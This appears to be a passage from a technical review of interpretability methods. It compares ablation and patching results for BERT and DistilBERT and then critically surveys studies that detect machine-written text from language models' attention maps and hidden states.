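The table gives the reported percentage falls in logit difference. The last two columns convert these into logits, using starting differences of 1.17 for BERT and 0.49 for DistilBERT.

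| Component | BERT, % | DistilBERT, % | BERT, logits | DistilBERT, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number-detecting head | 6.57 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Number-moving head | 10.83 | 44.34 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Feed-forward step in BERT's layer 7 and DistilBERT's layer 3 | 84.35 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Final feed-forward step | 76.68 | 4.98 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

Haskins and Adams conclude that DistilBERT depends more heavily than BERT on individual components, probably because it has fewer parameters and so less room for alternatives. The two heads fit this account, as does a larger test with 384 examples. In that test, ablating a single head or feed-forward step lowered performance by an average of 6.3% in BERT and 16.9% in DistilBERT. However, BERT has 156 of these components and DistilBERT has 78. If both models spread the same work over all their components, we would expect the average drop to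 be about twice as large in DistilBERT, so only part of the difference needs another explanation.

### Similar activations, different use

The final feed-forward steps of BERT and DistilBERT had an activation similarity of 0.928, higher than the 0.842 for the pair in layers 7 and 3. Yet ablating the step removed more than three quarters of BERT's logit difference and only a twentieth of DistilBERT's. Comparing only the activations would have suggested that the two steps do the same job. Haskins and Adams take the result as a sign that the models solve the task in different ways.

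Their similarity measure can miss such a discrepancy. It compares the directions in which activations vary, so two steps can score highly even if one contributes much larger vectors than the other. It also covers all the tokens in the text, but the final feed-forward step affects the prediction only at the token where the model gives its answer, because no attention step follows. The two models could be very similar at every other token and still differ at that one.

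Haskins and Adams also propose an overall alignment score. For each pair of components, they multiply the similarity of the activations by one minus the difference in the components' influence on the task, then average over all pairs. BERT and DistilBERT scored 0.887, compared with 0.945 for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. But most components have little influence on a simple task in either model, so the second factor is close to 1 for most pairs. The average therefore mainly reflects similarity of activations, and one large difference between the models, such as the one at the final feed-forward step, hardly lowers it. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.765.

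### A task DistilBERT can barely do

DistilBERT does poorly at the task, which seriously weakens the comparison with BERT. Its logit difference of 0.49 means that it gives the right number only 1.6 times the probability of the wrong one. In the paper's main comparison, which used 384 examples, its logit difference was −0.17, so on average it scored the wrong number higher. BERT's logit difference was also lower there, at 0.71 instead of 1.17. Judging by the narrow margins of error in the main comparison, these gaps are too large to be sampling error, so the two comparisons probably used different examples or settings.

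Percentage drops can mislead when the baseline is as small as DistilBERT's. Ablating the number-moving head causes a percentage drop four times as large in DistilBERT as in BERT, but the drop in logits is only 1.7 times as large. Ablating the feed-forward step in layer 3 of DistilBERT and layer 7 of BERT causes a larger percentage drop in DistilBERT, but the drop in logits is twice as large in BERT.

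Taken literally, DistilBERT's two losses of exactly 100% mean that removing either of two quite different components leaves a logit difference of exactly zero, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The reported losses may be capped at 100%, although the paper's formula includes no cap. If they are capped, the true losses could be larger than 0.49.

The contrast in the final feed-forward step does not depend on the choice of units, since the loss is 0.89 logits in BERT and 0.02 in DistilBERT. But it comes from one task, and DistilBERT may not have learned what BERT's final step does for that task. The result is therefore good evidence that similar activations can have different effects, but weaker evidence about how DistilBERT works on tasks it can do well.

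The GPT-2 comparison is more reliable because both models could do the task, with logit differences of 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2. Ablating the number-detecting head reduced the logit difference by 33% (about 2.0 logits) in GPT-2 and by 88% (about 3.3 logits) in DistilGPT-2. Even a distilled model that performs well can therefore depend more on single components than the original model does.

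A better choice for DistilBERT would be the Mary and John task that DistilGPT-2 failed, in which the model has to name the person John gave something to. Haskins and Adams report a logit difference of 3.69 for DistilBERT and 5.27 for BERT on this task. Matching and ablating the two models' components on it would give much more reliable percentages.

### Backup components

A component can matter even if removing it changes little, because another may compensate. Researchers have found *backup heads* in GPT-2 that contribute little until an ablation disables the head they replace. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation offset about 70% of the loss. If a head normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference and its backup supplies 0.7 after the ablation, the difference falls by only 0.3.

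The 6.57% loss from ablating BERT's number-detecting head could mean that BERT hardly uses this head, or that BERT uses it but has a good backup. In the second case, DistilBERT's larger loss would reflect the lack of a backup rather than a more important head. Ablating several of BERT's number-detecting heads together would help distinguish these explanations, because a backup can't compensate if it is also removed.

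Some components lower the score for the right answer. Suppose three heads add 1.0 each and a fourth subtracts 1.0, for a total of 2.0. A researcher who keeps only two of the helpful heads also gets 2.0 and may conclude that these two explain the whole score, although this explanation omits half of the heads involved.

### Combinations that no text produces

Patching uses activations from real texts, so it usually disturbs a network less than zero ablation does, but it may still combine activations that no ordinary sentence would produce together. If a researcher patches the hidden state of "loved" into the sentence with "hated", later layers receive a positive word while the other tokens' hidden states already contain information from a negative one. DistilBERT's response to this mixture may not reflect how it processes real reviews.

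*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts, and control patches from unrelated states. If patching in the hidden state of an unrelated word raises the positive score as much as patching in that of "loved", the original result had little to do with sentiment.

The texts can also be unnatural. Van Marken and Petcu tested how TAS-B responds when a document repeats a query word many times. The extra word lowered the relevance score in about 8% of pairs with one to two repetitions added at the end, and in 39% with ten to eleven. They excluded these pairs from the patching results, so those results describe only documents on which TAS-B behaved as they expected.

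### Choosing the measure

The choice of output measure can affect whether an ablation appears to have an effect. Suppose ablating a head always lowers the classifier's logit difference by 2. If the difference for one review falls from 6 to 4, the probability of "positive" drops only from 99.8% to 98.2%. If the difference for another review falls from 1 to −1, the probability drops from 73% to 27% and the label changes. Counting changed labels would reveal an effect only in the second review, even though the logit difference fell by the same amount in both.

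Huang shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of ablation's effects. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of a set of arithmetic problems. Ablation can't lower a score of zero, and when accuracy is near 100%, ablation can make a model much less confident without changing any of its answers. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the right answer, which can still change in both cases.

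Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, but warn that it can rise when a patch only damages the model. In the worked example, the corrupted run had a logit difference of −1.0. A patch that destroyed all the relevant information and left both answers equally likely would raise it to 0, which would count as a recovery of a third. To catch this, a researcher can check the two answers' scores separately. If only the wrong answer's score fell, the patch may not have restored anything.

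*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) confirms that the choice of measure and the method of corrupting the text can change which components seem important. It tested only decoders, so some of its specific recommendations may not apply to DistilBERT.

### Comparing with randomly chosen heads

The effect of an ablation also has to be compared with a control. Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The selected heads therefore matter for the copying task.

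However, the selected heads may matter just as much for other tasks. Huang compared their effect on copying with their effect on arithmetic, and the difference was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run, the difference was even smaller (p = 0.274). The selected heads did pass this test in DistilGPT-2, so the result can differ even between a model and its distilled version.

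The same control would apply to a DistilBERT head that seems to detect the turn at "but" in a film review. Suppose ablating the head lowers the positive score by 0.8 on reviews that turn from criticism to praise, and by 0.7 on reviews with no such turn. The classifier evidently depends on the head, but the similar drops give little support to the idea that the head specifically handles "but".

### Interactions between components

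Patching one component measures its effect while the rest of the network is in a particular state, and that effect may differ if another component changes. Suppose the clean logit difference is 2.0. Changing head A while holding a later head B at its clean output lowers it to 1.5, and changing B alone lowers it to 1.2. If the effects add up, changing both should give 0.7. A measured value of 0.2 would mean B's effect had grown from 0.8 to 1.3 because A had changed.

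*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why ordinary patching can miss this. Patching A makes B recompute its output from the new input, and patching B leaves A clean, so neither experiment covers the case in which A has changed and the researcher has set B's value.

Patching a model's components one at a time does not fully determine how its score depends on them in a simplified case where one number describes each component's output, the connections between components are linear, and the score is a cubic function of those numbers. With two components, the function has 10 coefficients, but patching supplies only 7 independent constraints, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, which leaves 71% undetermined.

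Connections in real networks are not exactly linear, so patching a single site gives some information about interactions, but often very little. Kadu and colleagues looked for an interaction in GPT-2 and two Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, its mean-square signal was more than ten times as large when they patched both sites together as when they patched only one.

They then measured an interaction directly in GPT-2, on the task with Mary and John, by changing an earlier head and a later "name-mover" head, separately and together. In a typical run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6% of its usual size, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17%. A further test on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, also found small interactions. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too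 small to distinguish reliably from rounding error.

Adding up separate effects worked well for this circuit. But Kadu and colleagues fixed the later head's output in each run, so they did not test whether the earlier head changes what the later one computes. A result for one GPT-2 circuit also may not hold for DistilBERT. Checking this is practical because DistilBERT's 72 heads form only 2,556 pairs.

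### The gradient shortcut

Patching every component of a large model takes a separate run for each one. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. It multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to each activation by the change that the patch would make:

estimated effect = g · δ

The estimated effect of a patch is g · δ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation and δ is the new activation minus the old one. The estimate is generally exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the output is 3a − a², and a patch changes the activation a from 0 to 1. The gradient at 0 is 3, so the estimated effect is 3, but the true effect is 2.

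*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured these errors in decoders with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components in each task, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. The estimate for one GPT-2 head was too small by a factor of 4.4, which ranked the head 27th instead of 7th. A researcher who used the shortcut to pick the 20 most important heads would have left it out.

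Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and the curvature at the patched component itself barely helps predict the error. Zhang and Wang therefore add a correction, ½ δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. In the example above, H is −2, so the correction is −1 and the estimate becomes exactly 2.

On GPT-2's version of the Mary and John task, applying the correction in one step reduced the average error from 18% to 12%, and applying it in five smaller steps reduced the error to 3%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five smaller steps lowered it to 18%.

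The shortcut is rarely necessary for DistilBERT, which is small enough to run on a phone. The model has 72 heads and 6 feed-forward steps, so patching all of them exactly takes 78 short runs per pair of texts, or 7,800 runs for 100 pairs.

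## What these analyses have found in machine-written text

Most researchers who run machine-written text through another model and examine that model's attention maps or hidden states are trying to distinguish the text from human writing. Their detectors often score above 95% on text similar to their training data, but lower on text that is paraphrased, covers new subjects or comes from new generators. The main results come from BERT and decoder models, not DistilBERT.

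### The topology of BERT's attention maps

In 2021, Kushnareva and colleagues turned BERT's attention maps into graphs and trained a linear classifier on features such as the number of separate pieces and loops in each graph. They tested it on three datasets in which humans wrote half the texts, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Accuracy, % | Web text and GPT-2 Small | Amazon reviews and GPT-2 XL | News and GROVER |
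|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Linear classifier on frozen BERT's [CLS] vector | 77.4 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| All topological features | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |

The topological features did about as well as fine-tuned BERT on all three datasets, but only the web-text score is high. That dataset also had the largest difference in vocabulary between human and machine texts. GPT-2 Small's texts contained about 532,000 distinct words, compared with 220,000 in the human texts. The machine texts were also 13% shorter on average, and their lengths varied nearly twice as much. In the Amazon reviews, vocabulary and length were almost equal, and accuracy was only 61.1%. But the machine-written reviews came from a larger version of GPT-2, so the cause of the lower accuracy is unclear.

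Word counts reached only 68.1% on the web texts, which suggests that ordinary vocabulary explains only part of the result. But word counts ignore words absent from the training texts. BERT receives such words as several pieces, which change the attention map. The topological features may therefore have detected odd words in GPT-2's output that the word counts missed.

A single feature gave 82% accuracy on the web texts. It depends on the *maximum spanning tree*, the set of links with the highest total weight that joins all the tokens without forming a loop. If the links between three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the tree keeps the first two, which total 0.9. With weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the total is only 0.68. BERT's attention was more concentrated on the tree for human text and more evenly spread for GPT-2 text.

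Kushnareva and colleagues also trained classifiers on text from GPT-2 Small and tested them on text from three larger versions of GPT-2. The topological classifier lost less accuracy than the others, including fine-tuned BERT. This result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding because all four generators are versions of GPT-2.

The researchers also tested which properties of a sentence a probe could predict from the topological features. The features preserved some information about sentence length and grammatical depth but lost most of the information about meaning. Topic therefore probably does not explain the detector's success, but length might. Cutting the texts to 128 tokens removed most of the difference in length, but the researchers did not report how well length alone would classify the texts.

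### Spotting unfamiliar text

The same kind of feature can show when a text is unlike a classifier's training data. Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023) tested this on human-written texts in *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*. They used headlines and summaries of political and entertainment news as the familiar texts, and measured each new text's distance from them using either topological features of BERT's attention maps or BERT's [CLS] vectors.

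| AUROC for unfamiliar texts | Frozen BERT: topology | Frozen BERT: [CLS] | Fine-tuned BERT: topology | Fine-tuned BERT: [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Business news from the same source | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

The two methods failed on different texts. [CLS] vectors placed some film reviews close to entertainment news because the subjects were similar. Topological features separated the reviews well but barely distinguished between kinds of news. Pollano and colleagues attribute the weak separation of news to the texts' similar sentence structure and length.

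Length and formatting could also explain much of the success on film reviews. The reviews that the topological method flagged most confidently contained long rows of dots, asterisks and leftover web-page code. Persistence entropy, one of the features, measures how evenly the total length of the bars in a barcode is divided among them. A text of n tokens has up to n − 1 finite bars for its separate pieces, so the highest possible entropy is log₂(n − 1). That maximum is 3.2 for a ten-token headline and 7.6 for a 200-token review, so a long review can look unfamiliar just because of its length.

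### AEyeDE

*AEyeDE* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that learns its own features from attention maps. The detector averages the maps from every head and layer of a decoder, then cuts squares of 128 by 128 tokens along the diagonal of the averaged map. A small convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, classifies the text from these squares.

They took texts by four generators from RAID, a public benchmark for detectors, using 26,700 machine-written and 12,900 human texts for each generator. In the matched test, they trained a separate detector for each generator, with a proxy from the same or a related family. In the pooled test, they trained on a mixture of texts from Cohere's model, GPT-2 and Llama 2, and added Mistral texts only for testing.

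| Proxy | Matched: F1 | Matched: best other method's F1 | Matched: AUROC | Pooled: F1 | Pooled: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 0.980 | 0.882 | 0.995 | 0.762 | 0.807 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.980 | 0.837 | 0.997 | 0.748 | 0.789 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.754 | 0.793 |
| Mistral | 0.963 | 0.827 | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.789 |

About 67% of the test texts were machine-written, so labelling every text as machine-written would give an accuracy of 67% and an F1 of 0.81. AEyeDE's pooled accuracy was about 72%, and its pooled F1 was below 0.81. It did better when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. It then caught 57% to 59% of the machine-written ones, more than any competing method. In the matched test it caught 89% to 99%.

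The pooled test also mixed several generators and added an unfamiliar one, so the drop in score from the matched test doesn't establish that a proxy has to come from the generator's family. AEyeDE did well with GPT-Neo as a proxy for ChatGPT, although different organisations developed the two models. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also report a single score for familiar and unfamiliar generators together, so we can't tell how many of Mistral's texts the detector caught.

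The researchers describe their approach as analysing how a text is produced, although a proxy's attention maps depend only on the finished text. Their translation experiment comes closer to that aim because the attention maps came from Marian, the model that had written the machine translations. They passed each source sentence and its translation through Marian and recorded the attention from the translation to the source. The detector's F1 was 0.746 for Arabic, 0.815 for German and 0.851 for French, compared with 0.710, 0.748 and 0.768 for a small classifier trained on the text alone. However, Marian's maps benefit from what it learned about translation, while the small classifier learned only from the detection data. A fairer baseline would be a probe on another trained translation model.

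### Where AEyeDE loses its advantage

On HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, AEyeDE had an F1 of 0.970. Three simpler methods that measure how predictable a text's words are to a language model did slightly better, with scores of 0.979 to 0.984. These methods work because machine-written text tends to contain more predictable words. AEyeDE's AUROC was marginally higher than theirs (0.995 compared with 0.990 to 0.992). An attention map therefore offers little practical benefit when the texts are this easy to tell apart.

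Nourbakhsh and colleagues then tested AEyeDE on Beemo, an outside dataset with equal numbers of human and machine-written texts. Accuracy was 66%, and the reported precision and recall imply that the detector labelled about half of the human texts as machine-written. Its AUROC was almost the same as that of GLTR, a much older method based on word probabilities (both 0.744). The percentages are consistent with a test on only 110 texts of each kind, which would give a margin of error of about six points. The researchers report the result for the Mistral proxy, which they note did best on this task, so the score may be slightly optimistic.

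Paraphrasing reduced the detectors' performance much more than changing the spelling did. The table gives results for the GPT-Neo proxy, whose detectors were trained only on unaltered texts.

| Test texts | Matched: AUROC | Matched: caught at 1% false positives | Pooled: AUROC | Pooled: caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.997 | 96% | 0.789 | 59% |
| Altered spelling | 0.998 | 96% | 0.835 | 59% |
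| Paraphrased by another model | 0.776 | 23% | 0.622 | 5% |

Paraphrasing changes a text's words and sentence structure, so its attention map changes too. The paraphrased texts were still machine-written, but another model had produced the final wording. The detector had apparently learned features of particular generators' text rather than a general sign of machine writing.

Simpler differences between the texts could account for part of the matched scores. The squares along the diagonal show where a text ends, so the network can use its length, and formatting symbols also affect the map. Topic is a less likely explanation because the human and machine-written texts answered the same prompts. But there were twice as many machine-written texts as human ones, and the researchers don't mention keeping all replies to a prompt in the same part of the data. They report no classifier based on length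 or formatting alone.

They also looked for visible patterns in the maps by grouping patches of 8 by 8 tokens. In HC3, the most distinctive pattern made up 20.7% of the patches in machine-written texts and 9.7% in human ones. In RAID, the most distinctive patterns were more common in human texts. The difference in a pattern's frequency between human and machine-written texts had almost no correlation with the effect of erasing it from the detector's input (−0.03 on average over the 15 most distinctive patterns). The visible patterns therefore differ in frequency between the two kinds of text but do not explain the detector's decisions.

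### A few dozen dimensions of frozen BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used hidden states instead of attention maps. They passed texts from RAID through a frozen BERT and recorded the [CLS] vector after each of its 12 layers, which gave 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers per text. They call these numbers neurons, although each is a dimension of a hidden state, not a unit in the feed-forward steps.

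For each of six generators, they used 3,750 machine-written texts and 3,750 human ones. They trained two linear probes, one that could use all 9,216 dimensions and one whose training pushed it to give most dimensions a weight of exactly zero. They repeated this 15 times with different divisions of the data and called a dimension *stable* if the second probe selected it at least 12 times.

| Generator | Stable dimensions | Accuracy, all dimensions | Accuracy, stable dimensions only |
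|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-2 | 60 | 95.9% | 91.3% |
| MPT-30B | 52 | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 45 | 97.1% | 93.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 48 | 98.6% | 96.0% |
| Cohere Command | 62 | 90.5% | 86.5% |

Fewer than 1% of the dimensions are therefore enough to achieve most of the accuracy. The figures in the last column may be slightly too high because the researchers used all 15 divisions to choose the stable dimensions, so most test texts had already influenced the choice.

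The stable dimensions differed between generators. On average, two generators shared 7% of their combined stable dimensions, which is 24 times the overlap expected by chance. For the four generators trained to follow instructions, 30% to 36% of the stable dimensions were in BERT's last layer, compared with 13% for GPT-2 and 4% for MPT-30B, neither of which had such training. Blicharz and Grunwald treat this contrast as a working hypothesis because only two of the generators lacked instruction training. The instruction-trained models may also produce text with similar lengths or formatting that affect BERT's last layer.

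To test transfer, the researchers used all 11 of RAID's generators and left one family out of training at a time. A probe on all dimensions identified the missing family's texts with 88.6% to 99.7% accuracy, and a probe on 91 to 125 dimensions chosen using the other families scored 76.3% to 93.7%. These are strong results for unfamiliar generators. However, the human texts are the source passages that the generators worked from, and the researchers mention leaving out only generators, so some human test texts may also have been in the training data, which would make the test easier.

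### What the patching experiment changed

Blicharz and Grunwald then patched the dimensions that the second probe had selected in each run (between 53 and 92), replacing their values for a human text with those from a machine-written text on the same kind of subject. They checked whether the probe that used all dimensions now labelled the human text as machine-written. For comparison, they patched the same number of randomly chosen dimensions. In a separate test, they replaced the values of the selected dimensions with their averages.

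| Generator | Human texts relabelled, selected dimensions | Human texts relabelled, random dimensions | Accuracy lost by ablation, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% | 0.32% | 0.11 |
| MPT-30B | 1.52% | 0.14% | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.73% | 0.12% | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.11 |
| Cohere Command | 8.15% | 0.79% | 1.06 |

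Patching the selected dimensions changed the label 10 to 16 times as often as patching random ones. Patching in the opposite direction, from human to machine-written texts, changed the label of 0.65% to 5.74% of texts. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the selected dimensions have a causal role in detection.

However, the researchers ran BERT only once on each text, stored the [CLS] vectors and patched the stored values. Only the probe received the patched values, so BERT's later layers did not recompute their results as they would in ordinary activation patching.

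For a linear probe, simple arithmetic gives the effect of such a patch. Replacing the values zᵢ in the selected set S with the donor text's values dᵢ changes the probe's score by

Σ wᵢ(dᵢ − zᵢ), summed over the dimensions i in S

where wᵢ is the probe's weight for dimension i. The label changes if this amount is large enough to carry the score past zero. In one example, the probe gave a human news article a 0.7% probability of being machine-written. Patching 62 dimensions from an article by Cohere's model raised this to 65.4%. In terms of the score, which is the logarithm of the odds, the patch added about 5.6 to a starting value of −5.0. The same procedure relabelled 47 of the 750 human texts in that run.

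The experiment therefore supports the causal claim that the probe's output depends on the selected dimensions. It doesn't establish that BERT's later computation depends on them. A stronger experiment would overwrite a dimension in an early layer, let the remaining layers run, and apply the probe to their new hidden states. It would still need a probe because frozen BERT has no output for "human" or "machine-written".

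Random dimensions are also a weak control, because the researchers chose the other dimensions for their ability to separate the two kinds of text. A stricter control would patch the chosen dimensions with values from another human text. If that changed nearly as many labels, the original effect would mostly be due to disturbing the activations, not to information about machine writing.

Patching the selected dimensions left the label unchanged for 92% to 99% of human texts, which is a reason for caution about Blicharz and Grunwald's description of those dimensions as "sufficient". The researchers respond that a patch changes fewer than 1% of the probe's inputs, so the comparison with random dimensions matters more than the raw percentage. The small losses from ablation fit this explanation, since thousands of other dimensions contain overlapping information. The separate probe that used only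 the stable dimensions provides stronger evidence that the selected dimensions are informative.

### Whether simple features explain the BERT result

Topic probably does not explain this result, because each machine-written text had a human source passage on the same subject. The researchers also checked four simple properties: variety of vocabulary, word length, sentence length and punctuation. For each generator, the strongest correlation between any of these properties and any of the ten most heavily weighted stable dimensions had an absolute value between 0.41 and 0.54, so the property explained 16% to 29% of that dimension's variance.

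The check does not measure how well a probe would classify the texts using all four properties together. It also omits total length and formatting, and the study reports no results for a word-count baseline or an untrained BERT. A [CLS] vector can contain information about all of these differences, so some of the 90.5% to 98.8% accuracy may come from them.

The researchers argue against a general word-length detector because the correlations with word length are positive for some generators and negative for others. But their table mostly lists different dimensions for different generators. The two dimensions that appear for more than one generator keep the same sign, with one rising with word length for GPT-4 and Llama 2 and the other falling with it for Mistral and Cohere. BERT may therefore represent word length in much the same way whichever model wrote the text.

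### Steering-vector detection

A steering vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that researchers often add to those states to change the model's behaviour. In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) used such directions only to measure texts. They ran each text through a frozen 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and averaged its tokens' hidden states at every layer. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to separate human-written from machine-written text and used the probe's weights as the direction. They scored each text at each layer by the cosine similarity between its average and the direction, then combined the scores with a second linear classifier.

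On DetectRL, a benchmark with texts by GPT-3.5, Claude, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, SV-Detect's AUROC was at least 0.998 when the training and test texts came from the same source. Fine-tuned encoders did nearly as well. SV-Detect had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar sources, where its average F1 was above 0.92 for each generator. Its average F1 was at least 0.95 for each type of altered text, including paraphrases.

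SV-Detect's resistance to paraphrasing contrasts with AEyeDE's sharp drop, but this does not establish that hidden states are more reliable than attention maps, because the tests differed. SV-Detect's training data for this test included other kinds of altered or specially prompted text, whereas AEyeDE was trained only on unaltered text. The benchmarks also used different generators and paraphrasing methods.

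The detector did worse when the subject changed. When Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained it on creative writing and tested it on news, AUROC fell to 0.818 with GPT-Neo as the proxy, but was 0.940 with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The choice of direction mattered even more, as directions based on a difference of means sometimes scored close to chance on a new subject.

Machine-edited text is also harder to detect than fully machine-written text. On MIRAGE, another benchmark, the researchers trained SV-Detect on 500 human texts and GPT-3.5-polished versions of them. Its AUROC was about 0.978 for text written from scratch by a model, but a competing detector did better on polished and rewritten text. Training separate directions for writing, polishing and rewriting improved the results substantially but required more training data.

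Unlike the AEyeDE and frozen-BERT studies, the SV-Detect study includes a baseline for length and formatting. The baseline is a linear classifier that uses features such as text length, headings, bold type, dashes, formal connecting words and leftover chatbot phrases. Its AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL and 0.76 to 0.82 on MIRAGE. SV-Detect scored 0.09 to 0.12 higher on DetectRL and 0.13 to 0.24 higher on MIRAGE. Surface features therefore explain much, but not all, of SV-Detect's performance.

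General vocabulary may explain some of SV-Detect's remaining advantage, because the baseline counted only chosen words and phrases. The researchers passed the directions through the models' final stage, which normally converts hidden states into word scores. In all four models they tried, the machine-written side gave high scores to "endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing". Words such as "anyway" and "basically" often appeared on the human side. A baseline that counted every word would show how much of the advantage comes from vocabulary.

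### DistilBERT as a detector

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, fine-tuned DistilBERT to distinguish human academic writing from machine-polished text. They had five models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, polish passages from research papers, books and Wikipedia, then trained separate detectors for each generator and subject area. DistilBERT's F1 ranged from 0.966 to 0.991, and RoBERTa's from 0.981 to 0.997.

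Identifying whether a human or one of five models wrote a text was harder. DistilBERT's F1 on this six-way task was 0.844 for science and technology, 0.784 for the humanities and 0.817 for social science, compared with about 0.17 for random guessing. When the training and test subjects differed, its F1 ranged from 0.592 to 0.828.

DistilBERT also performed worse when it learned a new generator after the others. Liu and colleagues trained it to recognise five of the six sources, then trained it further on texts from the sixth. Its average F1 over all six was 0.593, because the new training weakened its ability to recognise the earlier sources. The best method for limiting this loss raised the score to 0.645, still well below the 0.815 the model reached when trained on all six together. A detector that has to recognise text from new models would therefore need regular retraining on both old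 and new generators.

Topic probably does not explain the high scores on human and machine-polished text, since the polished passages covered the same subjects as the originals. Length and formatting are harder to rule out, because text lengths differed between generators and polishing can remove broken sentences or stray symbols left from extracting text from papers and books. The researchers also used only one polishing prompt for each kind of source, so DistilBERT may have learned the effects of those prompts rather than a general difference between human and machine writing.

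The generators were newer than those in RAID and DetectRL, which mostly date from 2023 or earlier, but still far behind the leading models of late 2026. DistilBERT's success at detecting text from GPT-2 or GPT-4o mini is weak evidence of how well it would detect a current model's writing.

There is even less evidence about DistilBERT's internals. Liu and colleagues used vectors from fine-tuned detectors, including DistilBERT, to classify texts by a new generator, given 1, 5 or 20 examples. They did not investigate what DistilBERT's vectors represented or which attention heads contributed to its decisions. Kushnareva and colleagues analysed BERT, as did Blicharz and Grunwald, while the AEyeDE and SV-Detect results come from decoders and a translation model. None of these studies analysed DistilBERT's attention maps on machine-written text.

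None of these studies used DistilBERT's internals to study refusals, bias or factual errors in another model's replies. The closest evidence on factual errors comes from Rathmayr and colleagues, who detected unsupported statements using proxy models much larger than DistilBERT.
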